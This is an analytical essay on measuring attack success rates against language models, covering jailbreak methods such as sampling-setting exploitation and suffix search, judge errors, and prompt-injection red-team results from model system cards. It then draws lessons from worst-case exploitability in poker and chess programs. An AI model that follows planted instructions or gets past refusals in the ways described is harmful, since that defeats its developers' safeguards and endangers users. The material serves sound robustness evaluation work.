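Two attack success rates can support a claim about relative safety if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing for the purpose at hand. The second, measurement validity, is that each reported rate accurately estimates its own underlying probability, α. A precise definition of success is not enough, because a tester could count an attack as successful whenever the response contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly without learning anything about safety.

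### One try against 392

The clearest failure of coherence that Chouldechova and colleagues describe comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues on jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The paper's method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, compared with 31% for GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request.

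But Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for judging. GCG produced one response per request, after 500 steps of search. If a request had a 1% chance of success per response, at least one of 392 independent responses would succeed 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98% of the time. The 89% and the 31% therefore don't show which method is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have counted the best of 392 strings that GCG tried during its search.

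To find out how much the settings mattered, they repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, with 49 responses per request under every setting. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time, except at the highest temperatures (higher temperatures make word choice more random). The chance that at least one of 49 responses succeeded rose with temperature, because the successes were spread over more requests.

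How success is spread across requests affects how much repeated tries help. Suppose two of ten requests always succeed and the other eight never do. The success rate is 20% after one try at each request and still 20% after 49. If each request instead has a 20% chance of succeeding on every try, the single-try rate is also 20%, but practically all of them will succeed within 49 tries.

Simple repetition can also rival elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaking methods against a baseline of sending the plain request. They counted the best of about 50 tries per request for each method but gave the baseline only one try. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded on 31% of requests and the best method on 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request to the same model 50 times at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of requests. They used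 a different judge, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable either, but most of the other methods Chu and colleagues tested scored below 60% on this model.

### Requests and judges

Chu and colleagues' test also shows how the choice of requests can distort a success rate. They wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, yet in some categories models complied with 80% to 94% of the requests without any attack. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in the political category, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly permitted. Answers to permitted requests raise the measured success rate even though they violate no policy.

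Someone, or some program, must also decide whether each response counts as a success. In automated tests this judge is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the chance that the judge recognises a real success, and FPR (the false positive rate) the chance that it wrongly flags a failure. For single attempts, the expected measured rate is

E[measured rate] = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

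Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models that attackers can break half the time, and a judge that labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly counts 16%, which gives 46%. The models are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both, but the second model looks 14 points safer.

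A tester who has checked the judge against reliable verdicts, separately for each model, can correct this error by solving for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Few jailbreaking papers report how well their judge performs on each model, and the differences can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a judge built on ChatGPT.

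Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successes, and its errors are independent, then 200 attempts against a target that resists every attack will produce at least one apparent success 87% of the time. A test that counts the best of many attempts therefore needs either a far more accurate judge than a single-attempt test does, or people to check the successes by hand.

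### What a hundred attempts add

Anthropic publishes success rates for several attempt budgets, which shows how much repeated attempts add. The figures are for prompt injection, another name for the agent hijacking that NIST tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document on the model's capabilities and safety tests, describes a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Gray Swan selected attacks that people had devised in a public red-teaming arena and that worked against several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

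If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% after ten attempts and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% after a hundred. The ten-attempt prediction is fairly close to the reported figure, but the hundred-attempt prediction is far too high. About 37% of targets withstood a hundred attempts, compared with the fewer than 1% expected under this assumption.

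One possible reason is that some targets are harder to break than others. Let p be the chance that one attempt breaks a particular target. Averaged over all targets, the success rate after k attempts is

1 − E[(1 − p)^k].

Because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, its average is at least as large as its value at the average p. Differences between targets can therefore only lower the success rate below the prediction for identical targets. The reported figures are very close to those of a crude model in which each attempt succeeds about 7.5% of the time against 63% of targets and never against the other 37%.

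| Attempts | Reported | Identical targets | 63% vulnerable, 37% immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The good fit does not show that 37% of targets are immune, because a model with no immune targets can make almost the same predictions for one, ten and a hundred attempts. In this second model, an attempt succeeds 7.7% of the time against 61% of targets and once in 2,000 times against the other 39%. The predictions differ after 1,000 attempts, when the model with immune targets still predicts success against 63% of targets and the second model predicts 76%.

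Attempts may also depend on one another. If many of the stored attacks use the same trick, a target that resists one will probably resist the next, so a hundred attempts give the attacker far fewer than a hundred independent chances. A tester can't distinguish this explanation from differences between targets with only three percentages, and would need results for each target and then have to try new kinds of attack on the targets that resisted. An attacker who learns from failures would have the opposite effect, because later attempts would succeed more often than early ones.

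The 63% figure comes from tasks in which the model used software tools, and it doesn't carry over to other work. For coding, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks. When the model had extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before it acts, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates after 200 attempts would have been about 45% and 75%, so here too the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of scenarios. In tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen, Shade never succeeded when extended thinking was on.

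Some of these percentages rest on very few cases. In the computer-use test, the attack success rate against an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after 200 attempts was 85.7% without added safeguards and 92.9% with them. A later version of the test had 14 cases, and these figures match 12 and 13 out of 14, so the increase was probably one extra case.

### New benchmarks and stronger attackers

Newer models have much lower rates. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports success rates of 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15 on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. After 15 attempts, the rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for the most robust model from another developer. The drop from Opus 4.5's 63% to 1% probably reflects some real progress, but the two tests used different scenarios, attacks and maximum numbers of attempts.

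A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%. By September the rate for the same model was 4.8%. In the meantime, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and had begun to include "fallbacks", in which an older model answers requests that a safety classifier has blocked.

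An experiment's success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. In the 2026 coding test, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with thinking, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, but 27 of the 40 scenarios (67.5%) had at least one success. The per-attempt rate is more relevant to an attacker who gets only one chance, and the per-scenario rate to a defender who must prevent every leak.

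Whether a report counts successful attempts or affected scenarios can decide which model looks safer. In the computer-use test, two attempts out of 2,800 succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios. Five succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 did better by attempts and Opus 5 by scenarios, although Anthropic regards the difference in attempts as noise.

Testers can also leave some attempts out of the count. In its 2025 browser tests, Anthropic divided successes by the number of attacks each model encountered, because different models may take different routes through a website. The automated grader sometimes counted a failed attack as a success, which made the models look less robust than they were. The 2026 version avoids both problems by using environments in which the model always encounters the attack and a program that checks whether the planted instruction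 worked.

The attacker's strength made the largest difference. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, for models with thinking enabled.

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade |
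|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 of 40 | 86.87%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but much worse against the stronger one. The stronger attacker's 90.93% success rate comes from a test that Anthropic calls highly permissive, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the scenarios it would later attack, which real attackers can rarely do.

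Fallbacks complicate the table further by making it unclear which model Gray Swan was testing. In the first coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, so the 9.26% attack success rate mostly describes Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests, so this doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them. The combined rate is the relevant one for customers, because they use the combined system.

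Testers can also be wrong about their own settings. Gray Swan found that runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking, because a default setting had changed.

### What survives the critique

A security engineer might object that a failure matters under any test conditions. If one attempt in 10,000 yields usable instructions for making a weapon, the model can produce them, whatever the correct rate may be. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof". They criticize rates that researchers use as measurements. Any attack found also still sets a lower bound, but only if the success is real, so someone has to read the output. Anthropic checked by hand the attacks that succeeded in its 2026 browser test and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

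Knowing that a model can be broken isn't enough for a developer to decide which of two models to release or whether a repair helped. The most reliable comparisons for those decisions change one thing and keep the rest of the test the same. When Anthropic added a probe that inspects incoming material for planted instructions, the stronger Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%. This is good evidence that the probe stops many of that attacker's attempts, but weaker evidence about attackers who design their attacks to get past it. Counted by scenario, the improvement was small, with successes falling from 38 of 40 to 36.

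Rankings of models are less reliable because they can depend on the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. A ranking is more credible when several tests agree on it, but a stronger attacker could still overturn it, as happened with Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

An attack success rate of zero supports only a narrow claim. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of success per attempt is about 3/n. In the second coding test, no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the limit is about 0.1%. This limit applies only to requests of the same kind from the same attacker.

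An attack success rate of zero may also mean that the test has become too easy. Wallace and colleagues built their automated attacker after OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests could no longer measure improvement. Anthropic likewise promised stronger attacks after Opus 4.5 with extended thinking scored zero in the computer-use test. For its successor, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports computer-use attack success rates of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, also with extended thinking and no safeguards. The newer model may have been weaker, or the attacks may have improved. Running both versions of the attacker against both models would distinguish between these explanations.

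## Does worst-case loss predict results against actual opponents? The poker evidence

The success rates that red teams report depend on which attackers took part. For one version of poker, however, researchers have calculated exactly how much the strongest possible attacker would win from a given program. For a larger version, they have found lower bounds on that amount. Many of these programs also played in competitions, and several poker programs have played professionals, so we can compare the worst case with results against actual opponents.

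### How poker puts a number on weakness

The research uses two-player Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player may fold (give up the chips already bet), call (match the other player's bet) or raise. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, while in no-limit hold'em a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. Before each deal, one player must bet a set amount, the big blind, and the other must bet half that. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h), where a hand means one deal played to its end.

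A player who folds every hand loses one big blind in one seat and half of one in the other, an average of 750 mBB/h. Professionals aim to win at least 50 mBB/h.

One player's gain is the other's loss, so the definition of exploitability from rock-paper-scissors applies directly. Because the players swap seats after every hand, any advantage of position cancels out and the game value is zero. A program's exploitability is therefore its average loss against the best response to it. Scoring in chips is also finer than counting wins and losses, because a program with a single flaw loses chips because of it only in the hands where the flaw comes up.

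### The exact calculation in limit hold'em

A computer finds the best response to a fixed program by working backward from the end of the game. It has the program's full strategy, so it can calculate how likely the program is to reach each final position with each pair of private cards. It uses those probabilities to value its own cards, then steps back one decision at a time, picking the action with the highest value, until it reaches the first bet.

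Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states, and a computer examining three billion of them a second would need about ten years. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced this to just over a day on 72 processors without approximating. They organised the calculation around the public cards and the bets. For each combination of these, they valued all the possible pairs of private cards together, so they looked up the program's strategy only once instead of up to 1,326 times. Sorting the pairs by strength let them make a single pass through the list instead of comparing every pair with every other. They also treated deals that differ only in the names of the suits as one deal, which made the game tree 21.5 times smaller.

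They measured seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with the designers' permission. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) later added more of the programs' results against one another. All figures in the table are in mBB/h, and the match results have 95% confidence intervals.

| Program | Exploitability | Result against Rockhopper | Result against Hyperborean.IRO |
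|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 ± 2 | |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 ± 4 | 3 ± 4 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 | 3 ± 6 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | | 3 ± 4 |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 ± 6 | −31 ± 5 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 | −2 ± 4 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 | −70 ± 5 |

Rockhopper won the competition, although a perfect opponent would have won more than twice as much from it as from Hyperborean.IRO. PULPO, the second most exploitable of the seven programs, won a separate event that rewarded total winnings against all opponents. Exploitability was still somewhat useful as a predictor, since the two programs that lost heavily were both among the three most exploitable. Exploitability predicted results better in the 2012 competition, where Eric Jackson's Slumbot won both events and had the lowest exploitability of the four programs that Johanson measured, at 91 mBB/h.

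### A ceiling that opponents seldom reach

Exploitability is the most any opponent can win against a strategy, but it doesn't measure how much a particular opponent will win. PULPO's exploitability was 399 mBB/h, and Rockhopper won 9 mBB/h against it.

The designers of most of these programs aimed for an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit, rather than for winnings close to the ceiling. An equilibrium strategy does not adjust to exploit other players' mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who picks each move at random with equal probability only breaks even on average against a player who always chooses rock, even though always choosing paper would win every round. A competition among near-equilibrium programs therefore contains few real attackers. PULPO was an exception, because its design accepted more exploitability in return for larger winnings from weak opponents.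 It won 125 mBB/h from Littlerock, about 30% of the ceiling.

Lowering a program's exploitability can make its results worse. These programs could not solve the whole game, so they solved a simplified one that treated similar cards as identical. According to Johanson, when the two sides of the simplified game get different levels of detail, the side with more detail tends to produce a strategy that is more exploitable but wins more from a wide range of weaker players. The side with less detail tends to produce the reverse.

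The simplified game could also mislead designers about their progress. Johanson and colleagues tracked two programs as training went on. Exploitability in the simplified game kept falling, but only the exact calculation revealed that in real limit hold'em it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly.

Worst-case loss does predict results when it is low enough. In 2015 a University of Alberta team that included Johanson announced Cepheus, a limit hold'em program whose exploitability is 0.986 mBB/h. The computation took about 900 processor-years. No opponent, however much they know about Cepheus, can expect to win more than a thousandth of a big blind per hand against it.

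They would also struggle to find out whether they were winning. The margins of error in Johanson's records of online play imply that results in limit hold'em have a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds per hand. With an edge of e mBB/h, a player's expected winnings reach two standard errors above zero after about

n = (2 × 5,000 / e)² hands.

For an edge of 135 mBB/h this is about 5,500 hands, and for 0.986 mBB/h it is about 100 million. The first figure applies only if the player already knows how to win the full 135. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could do so without knowing the program's complete strategy in advance.

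### Local best response, step by step

Worst-case loss is infeasible to calculate exactly in no-limit hold'em, because the competition version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ in limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a substitute called local best response, which needs little computation. It is an attacking player that chooses its actions during the game without computing a complete counter-strategy.

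The attacker first works out which cards its opponent might hold. At the start of a hand it considers every pair equally likely, apart from those that include its own cards. Each time the program acts, the attacker looks up how likely the program was to take that action with each pair, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new π(h) = π(h) · σ(a | h) / Σ_h′ π(h′) · σ(a | h′).

Here π(h) is the probability that the program holds the pair h, and σ(a | h) is the probability that it takes action a in the current position when it holds h. Suppose the program is equally likely to have a strong or a weak pair, and it raises 80% of the time with a strong one and 20% with a weak one. After a raise, the chance that it has a strong pair is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

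Next the attacker compares its possible actions, looking one action ahead. It assumes that the program may fold in reply to a bet, but that otherwise both players will check (pass without betting) or call until all the cards are out. Let w be its chance of winning against the program's possible cards, P the chips in the pot, and c the amount it must add to call. Folding has a value of 0, and calling has a value of

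U(call) = w·P − (1 − w)·c.

For a bet or raise of b, the attacker calculates the probability f that the program folds, and its own chance of winning, w′, against the pairs with which the program would continue:

U(bet b) = f·P + (1 − f)·[w′·(P + b) − (1 − w′)·(c + b)].

It then takes the action with the highest value. For example, suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and the attacker has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 4 big blinds. If a bet of 10 would make the program fold 60% of the time, and the attacker would win 25% of the time when called, then betting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 big blinds. Betting is worth more because the program folds too often, so the attacker bluffs.

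The assumption about checking and calling is usually false, but the result is still valid because the assumption affects only which actions the attacker chooses. Lisý and Bowling measured the attacker's winnings by playing out tens of thousands of real hands. Since the attacker follows the rules of poker, its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability, apart from sampling error.

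The attacker must be able to find out what the program would do with every pair of cards the program might hold, which no opponent at the table can do. But designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle should expect this kind of attacker.

### Programs that were safer folding

The top three no-limit programs in the 2016 competition were Baby Tartanian8, Slumbot and Act1. In each match between them, the winner's margin was less than 24 mBB/h. Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot and Act1, along with two older Hyperborean programs, but Baby Tartanian8's designers could not take part in time. The table gives the attacker's winnings in mBB/h. When the attacker bet only in the last two rounds, it checked or called in the first two.

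| What the attacker could do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Also bet the size of the pot or all its chips, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |

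Lisý and Bowling concluded that, after allowing for sampling error, every program tested could lose more than 3,180 mBB/h to its worst-case opponent. Folding every hand would have lost less than a quarter as much. In the competition, the best programs had differed by less than half the margin a professional considers good.

Act1 had the lowest measured losses but finished behind Slumbot and lost to it directly. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) calls the two statistically indistinguishable in head-to-head play, so the defeat may have been luck. Act1's highest measured loss was 700 mBB/h lower than Slumbot's, but the results against actual opponents showed no sign of a comparable advantage. The measurements also don't prove that Act1 is less exploitable, because each is only a lower bound on worst-case loss, and a better attacker might raise Act1's bound above Slumbot's.

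Most of the losses came from the way the programs grouped their cards. The attacker won thousands of mBB/h with only pot-sized and all-in bets, which such programs nearly always include in their simplified games, so it didn't need unfamiliar bets to win. It took advantage of programs that treated different cards as the same, while basing its own play on the exact cards it held.

The last row of the table shows how the attacker's limitations can affect the result. Letting the attacker bet in all four rounds gave it more choices, yet its winnings against Hyperborean 2014 fell from 4,675 to 574 mBB/h. It bet greedily in the early rounds, which made the program fold hands in which the attacker could have won much more later. A test using only that version of the attacker would have found a weakness about one-eighth as large.

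### What a failed attack proves

An attack can fail completely against a program that is easy to beat. Lisý and Bowling demonstrated this with a program that always calls. Its best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything whenever it is more likely to win than lose. With 200 big blinds at stake, it bets on half the hands and wins three-quarters of those bets, for an average of

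½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand,

or 50,000 mBB/h. Local best response won 49,000 mBB/h if it had to wait until the third round to bet. If it could only fold or call, it won nothing.

A more realistic case was a large program that did not group its cards at all. It took about 14 processor-years to compute and filled almost two terabytes. To make the computation feasible, its designers gave both players 100 big blinds instead of 200 and limited the actions to fold, call, a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet. Local best response lost 536 mBB/h to the program when it used the same four actions. An observer could easily have taken this as a sign that the program was nearly unbeatable.

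Two further measurements show how wrong that would have been. Lisý and Bowling computed the full best response within the same four actions, and it won 90 mBB/h, so the attacker had missed a winning strategy within its own restrictions. When they let the attacker choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mBB/h. The program treated any bet size missing from its strategy as the nearest one included, which was often a costly mistake. With only the smallest legal bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and the all-in bet, the attacker still won 1,849 mBB/h.

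The attacker went from losing 536 mBB/h to winning 2,403 against the same program, and the only change was in the actions the attacker was allowed. Patching the program made little difference. With soft translation, in which the program chooses at random between the two nearest familiar bets, the attacker still won about 1,981 mBB/h.

The same caution applies to better programs such as DeepStack, developed by Moravčík and colleagues, which largely avoids both of these weaknesses. It works out a new strategy at each decision for the exact cards and bets on the table, rather than storing a complete one, and uses neural networks to estimate what will happen later in the hand. Local best response lost to it in all four versions of the test, by between 383 and 775 mBB/h. One version used the same 56 bet sizes with which local best response had badly beaten the large program.

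This is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the flaws that local best response is good at finding. It doesn't show that DeepStack's exploitability is low, because local best response also lost by hundreds of mBB/h to a program it could have beaten. Moravčík and colleagues accept that their tests don't prove DeepStack flawless, and conclude that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

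They also proved an upper bound. If the networks' estimates have an error below ε, and the program runs T rounds of calculation at each decision, its exploitability is less than

k₁·ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But the proof assumes that the program considers every legal bet. To play at human speed, the real DeepStack considers only a few, which voids the guarantee.

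In *OpenHoldem*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) ran local best response against a program that had learned no-limit hold'em by playing earlier versions of itself. The attacker lost 336 mBB/h over 40,000 hands. They took this as a sign of low exploitability, which is more than the test can support. They also proposed a stronger test, training an adversarial policy against the program, but for this program they reported only the local best response result.

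### Programs against people

Professionals know how to look for weaknesses and have good reason to. In 2007 Polaris, a limit hold'em program from the University of Alberta, narrowly lost to professionals, and in 2008 a new version narrowly beat them. The 2008 version switched between five strategies, and Johanson and colleagues later calculated that a perfect opponent could win between 227 and 264 mBB/h from each. The professionals fell far short of that, but the switching may have made Polaris harder to exploit than any one of its strategies. The raw result was also too close to be statistically significant, although Johanson later removed some of the luck from the results and found that Polaris had played better than the professionals.

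In no-limit hold'em, four professionals played 80,000 hands against Claudico in 2015 and won by 91 mBB/h. People in poker considered this a huge margin, but Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, notes that even after that many hands the result was on the edge of statistical significance. Claudico relied on a simplified version of the game, like the programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, but it also recalculated parts of its strategy near the end of a hand. Nobody has published its exploitability. If it was as exploitable as those programs, the professionals won about 3% of what a worst-case opponent could have won.

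DeepStack did much better against people. In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against it, and it won 492 mBB/h. Moravčík and colleagues then corrected for lucky cards and for chance in DeepStack's own choices, which gave 486 ± 40 mBB/h. Eleven players finished the requested 3,000 hands. By the corrected measure, DeepStack was ahead of all eleven, and ten of those results were statistically significant.

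DeepStack was a frozen model. It chose its actions partly at random, but a fixed calculation set the probabilities, and it did not adapt to its opponents. The professionals who played it could in principle have studied it and improved, but 3,000 hands gave them very little to learn from. Over that many hands, the margin of error on a player's raw winnings was at least ±575 mBB/h, so a player who had found a real weakness worth 200 mBB/h couldn't have told from the score. The top-ranked player finished 515 mBB/h ahead in chips, but the corrected estimate was a loss of 70 mBB/h. The incentives were also modest, with prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars for the top three.

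These matches suggest one reason why actual losses fall so far below the worst case. Local best response uses the program's probabilities directly, while a person has to infer them from a few thousand noisy results. Libratus, which beat four leading specialists in January 2017, made this even harder by repairing weak spots overnight.

Other programs' winnings have also fallen far short of the worst case. Li and colleagues played four of their own programs against Slumbot, the 2018 competition winner, for 100,000 hands each. Three won, by 57, 103 and 111 mBB/h, and the fourth lost by 20. The program that won by 57 followed rules written by skilled players. These were clear wins by professional standards, but far smaller than the 4,020 mBB/h that local best response won from the 2016 Slumbot. The comparison is rough because the two versions of Slumbot may differ in exploitability.

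### Exploits that suit one opponent

An opponent who knows about a weakness may still have good reason not to exploit it fully. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) notes that best responses often perform poorly when the model of the opponent is wrong. It proposes solving a modified game to find a strategy that exploits a suspected weakness but limits the loss if the weakness isn't there. In the paper's Texas hold'em experiments, these strategies were substantially more robust than best responses and still exploited the suspected weakness.

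The rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time shows why a compromise can be attractive. An attacker who always plays paper wins 0.25 points per round on average from this player, but loses a full point per round to anyone who always plays scissors. An attacker who plays paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third wins 0.167 points per round from the same player, which is a third less, but loses at most 0.333 per round on average against any opponent, which is two-thirds less.

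Local best response does well only against some opponents. It won 4,020 mBB/h from Slumbot but lost to DeepStack in every version of the test, even though it could look up both programs' probabilities. A large win over one fixed program is therefore no evidence that the attacker plays good poker.

Poker players have reason to hold back because they lose chips when they misjudge an opponent. Attackers who lose nothing when an attempt fails have less reason to hold back, so the small winnings of real poker opponents are weaker evidence about them.

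Attackers can learn a good deal about a strategy by watching it in play, even without access to the strategy itself. Between 2007 and 2009, versions of Polaris played limit hold'em for play money on a website, mostly against amateurs, and won between 120 and 155 mBB/h. Johanson's group used a million of these games to model the human players as a single opponent, then computed a robust counter-strategy to that model. The new program won 341 ± 59 mBB/h, although it grouped its cards much more coarsely than the 2008 Polaris did. Johanson warns that this was not a controlled experiment, since different people may have played the two programs.

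## Do exploits of chess engines last? The record of anti-engine play

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so someone who beats a chess engine (a program that plays chess) has a complete record of how it happened. If the engine is deterministic, meaning it always makes the same move in the same position, anyone who copies the winner's moves will win too, even a beginner who doesn't understand them. In poker, luck hides the effect of exploiting a weakness, so a player can do it for thousands of hands without knowing whether the weakness is real.

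### All-or-nothing exploitability

Score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Nobody has proved how chess ends under perfect play, but Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, reports a "near-universal belief" that it is a draw, which would make the game value 0. When a deterministic engine π plays a given color, the opponent's moves settle the whole game. The engine's result against its best response is therefore

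v(π, BR(π)) = −1 if at least one sequence of moves beats π, and 0 if none does.

The result can't be higher than 0, because a perfect opponent never loses. Exploitability is then either 1 or 0, and it is 1 for every deterministic engine that has ever lost a game with that color.

This is why Timbers and colleagues could equate a strong program with one losing line with a program that resigns every game. In their 2020 preprint, they proposed measuring how hard an exploit is to learn by training an attacker against a fixed opponent and tracking how the attacker's results improve. The 2022 published version gives an example from Leduc poker, a tiny game used in research. A player who always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a strategy from a few rounds of an equilibrium-finding program has 1.01. The scores are nearly equal, but the second strategy was harder for the attacker to exploit.

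Their attacker combines a neural network with search, and it queries the opponent's program during the search to predict replies. In the preprint, it learned to beat a chess agent trained on 50,000 minibatches (small groups of positions) but failed against agents trained on 100,000 or more. In the published version, the only chess opponent moves at random, and the attacker earned 90% of the possible reward against it.

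More training may have removed the flaws the attacker could find. But an attacker that learns from its results needs to win occasionally, and against a strong opponent it may never win often enough to start learning. Timbers and colleagues attacked two Go agents trained by the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, and won about 20% of games against one and 40% against the other. They then started the attacker on an easier task, practising against AlphaZero running one simulation per move (a single step of looking ahead), and raised the number to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the usual 800. Its final win rate was around 90%, although the opponent at full strength was no weaker than before.

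The Go agent that lost more often to the attacker was the stronger of the two, winning about 77% of their games against each other. Someone choosing between them by a direct match would have picked the one that was easier to exploit. In the preprint, the Go attacker won by exploiting how the game is scored at the end, as Wang and colleagues' first adversary later did against KataGo.

### Plans beyond the engine's search

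People found exploits long before anyone trained a program to look for them, and the way engines choose moves explains where they looked. An engine examines the positions it can reach within some number of moves and gives each a number, mostly by counting material. A pawn is worth 100, a knight or bishop 300 to 350, and a rook about 500, with adjustments for things such as the safety of the king. It then works backward. If e_d(p) is the value of position p to the player whose turn it is, after a search d moves deep, then

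e_d(p) = max over p′ of [ −e_{d−1}(p′) ],

where p′ runs over the positions one move away. The minus sign is there because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Anything that happens more than d moves ahead affects the choice only if the adjustments at the end of the search hint at it.

According to Regan, engines often search further along captures and checks. This helps them most in tactical positions, where people tend to miscalculate, and least in closed ones, where locked pawns may keep the two sides apart for dozens of moves. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) lists closed positions among the weaknesses that players looked for in the 1990s, along with trapped pieces that an engine still counted at full value. Some players waited for the engine to weaken its own position. David Levy, a master who played several matches against programs, described this as "do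 nothing but do it very well".

In 1991, the Australian master Darryl Johansen used a closed position against Deep Thought, the forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue. He blocked the center with a pawn on his seventh move. Deep Thought did not find the pawn advance that was its only active plan, and it shuffled its pieces while Johansen prepared an attack on the other side of the board. Johansen won in 37 moves.

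The Aegon tournaments, held in The Hague from 1986 to 1997, tested such methods every year. Equal numbers of people and computers took part, and every game was between a person and a computer. David Bronstein, who had played for the world championship in 1951, lost to the program Hitech there in 1990. He won the 1992 and 1993 events with a combined 11½ points out of 12 by making positions as complicated as possible, contrary to the usual advice. He would give up a pawn or so, expecting the engine to overvalue its extra material while he attacked its king. In 1993 he beat Hitech after trapping one of its rooks, which Hitech's evaluation still scored as a normal rook.

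The Harvard Cup, an American event with faster games, admitted only grandmasters on the human side. In the table the human score comes first.

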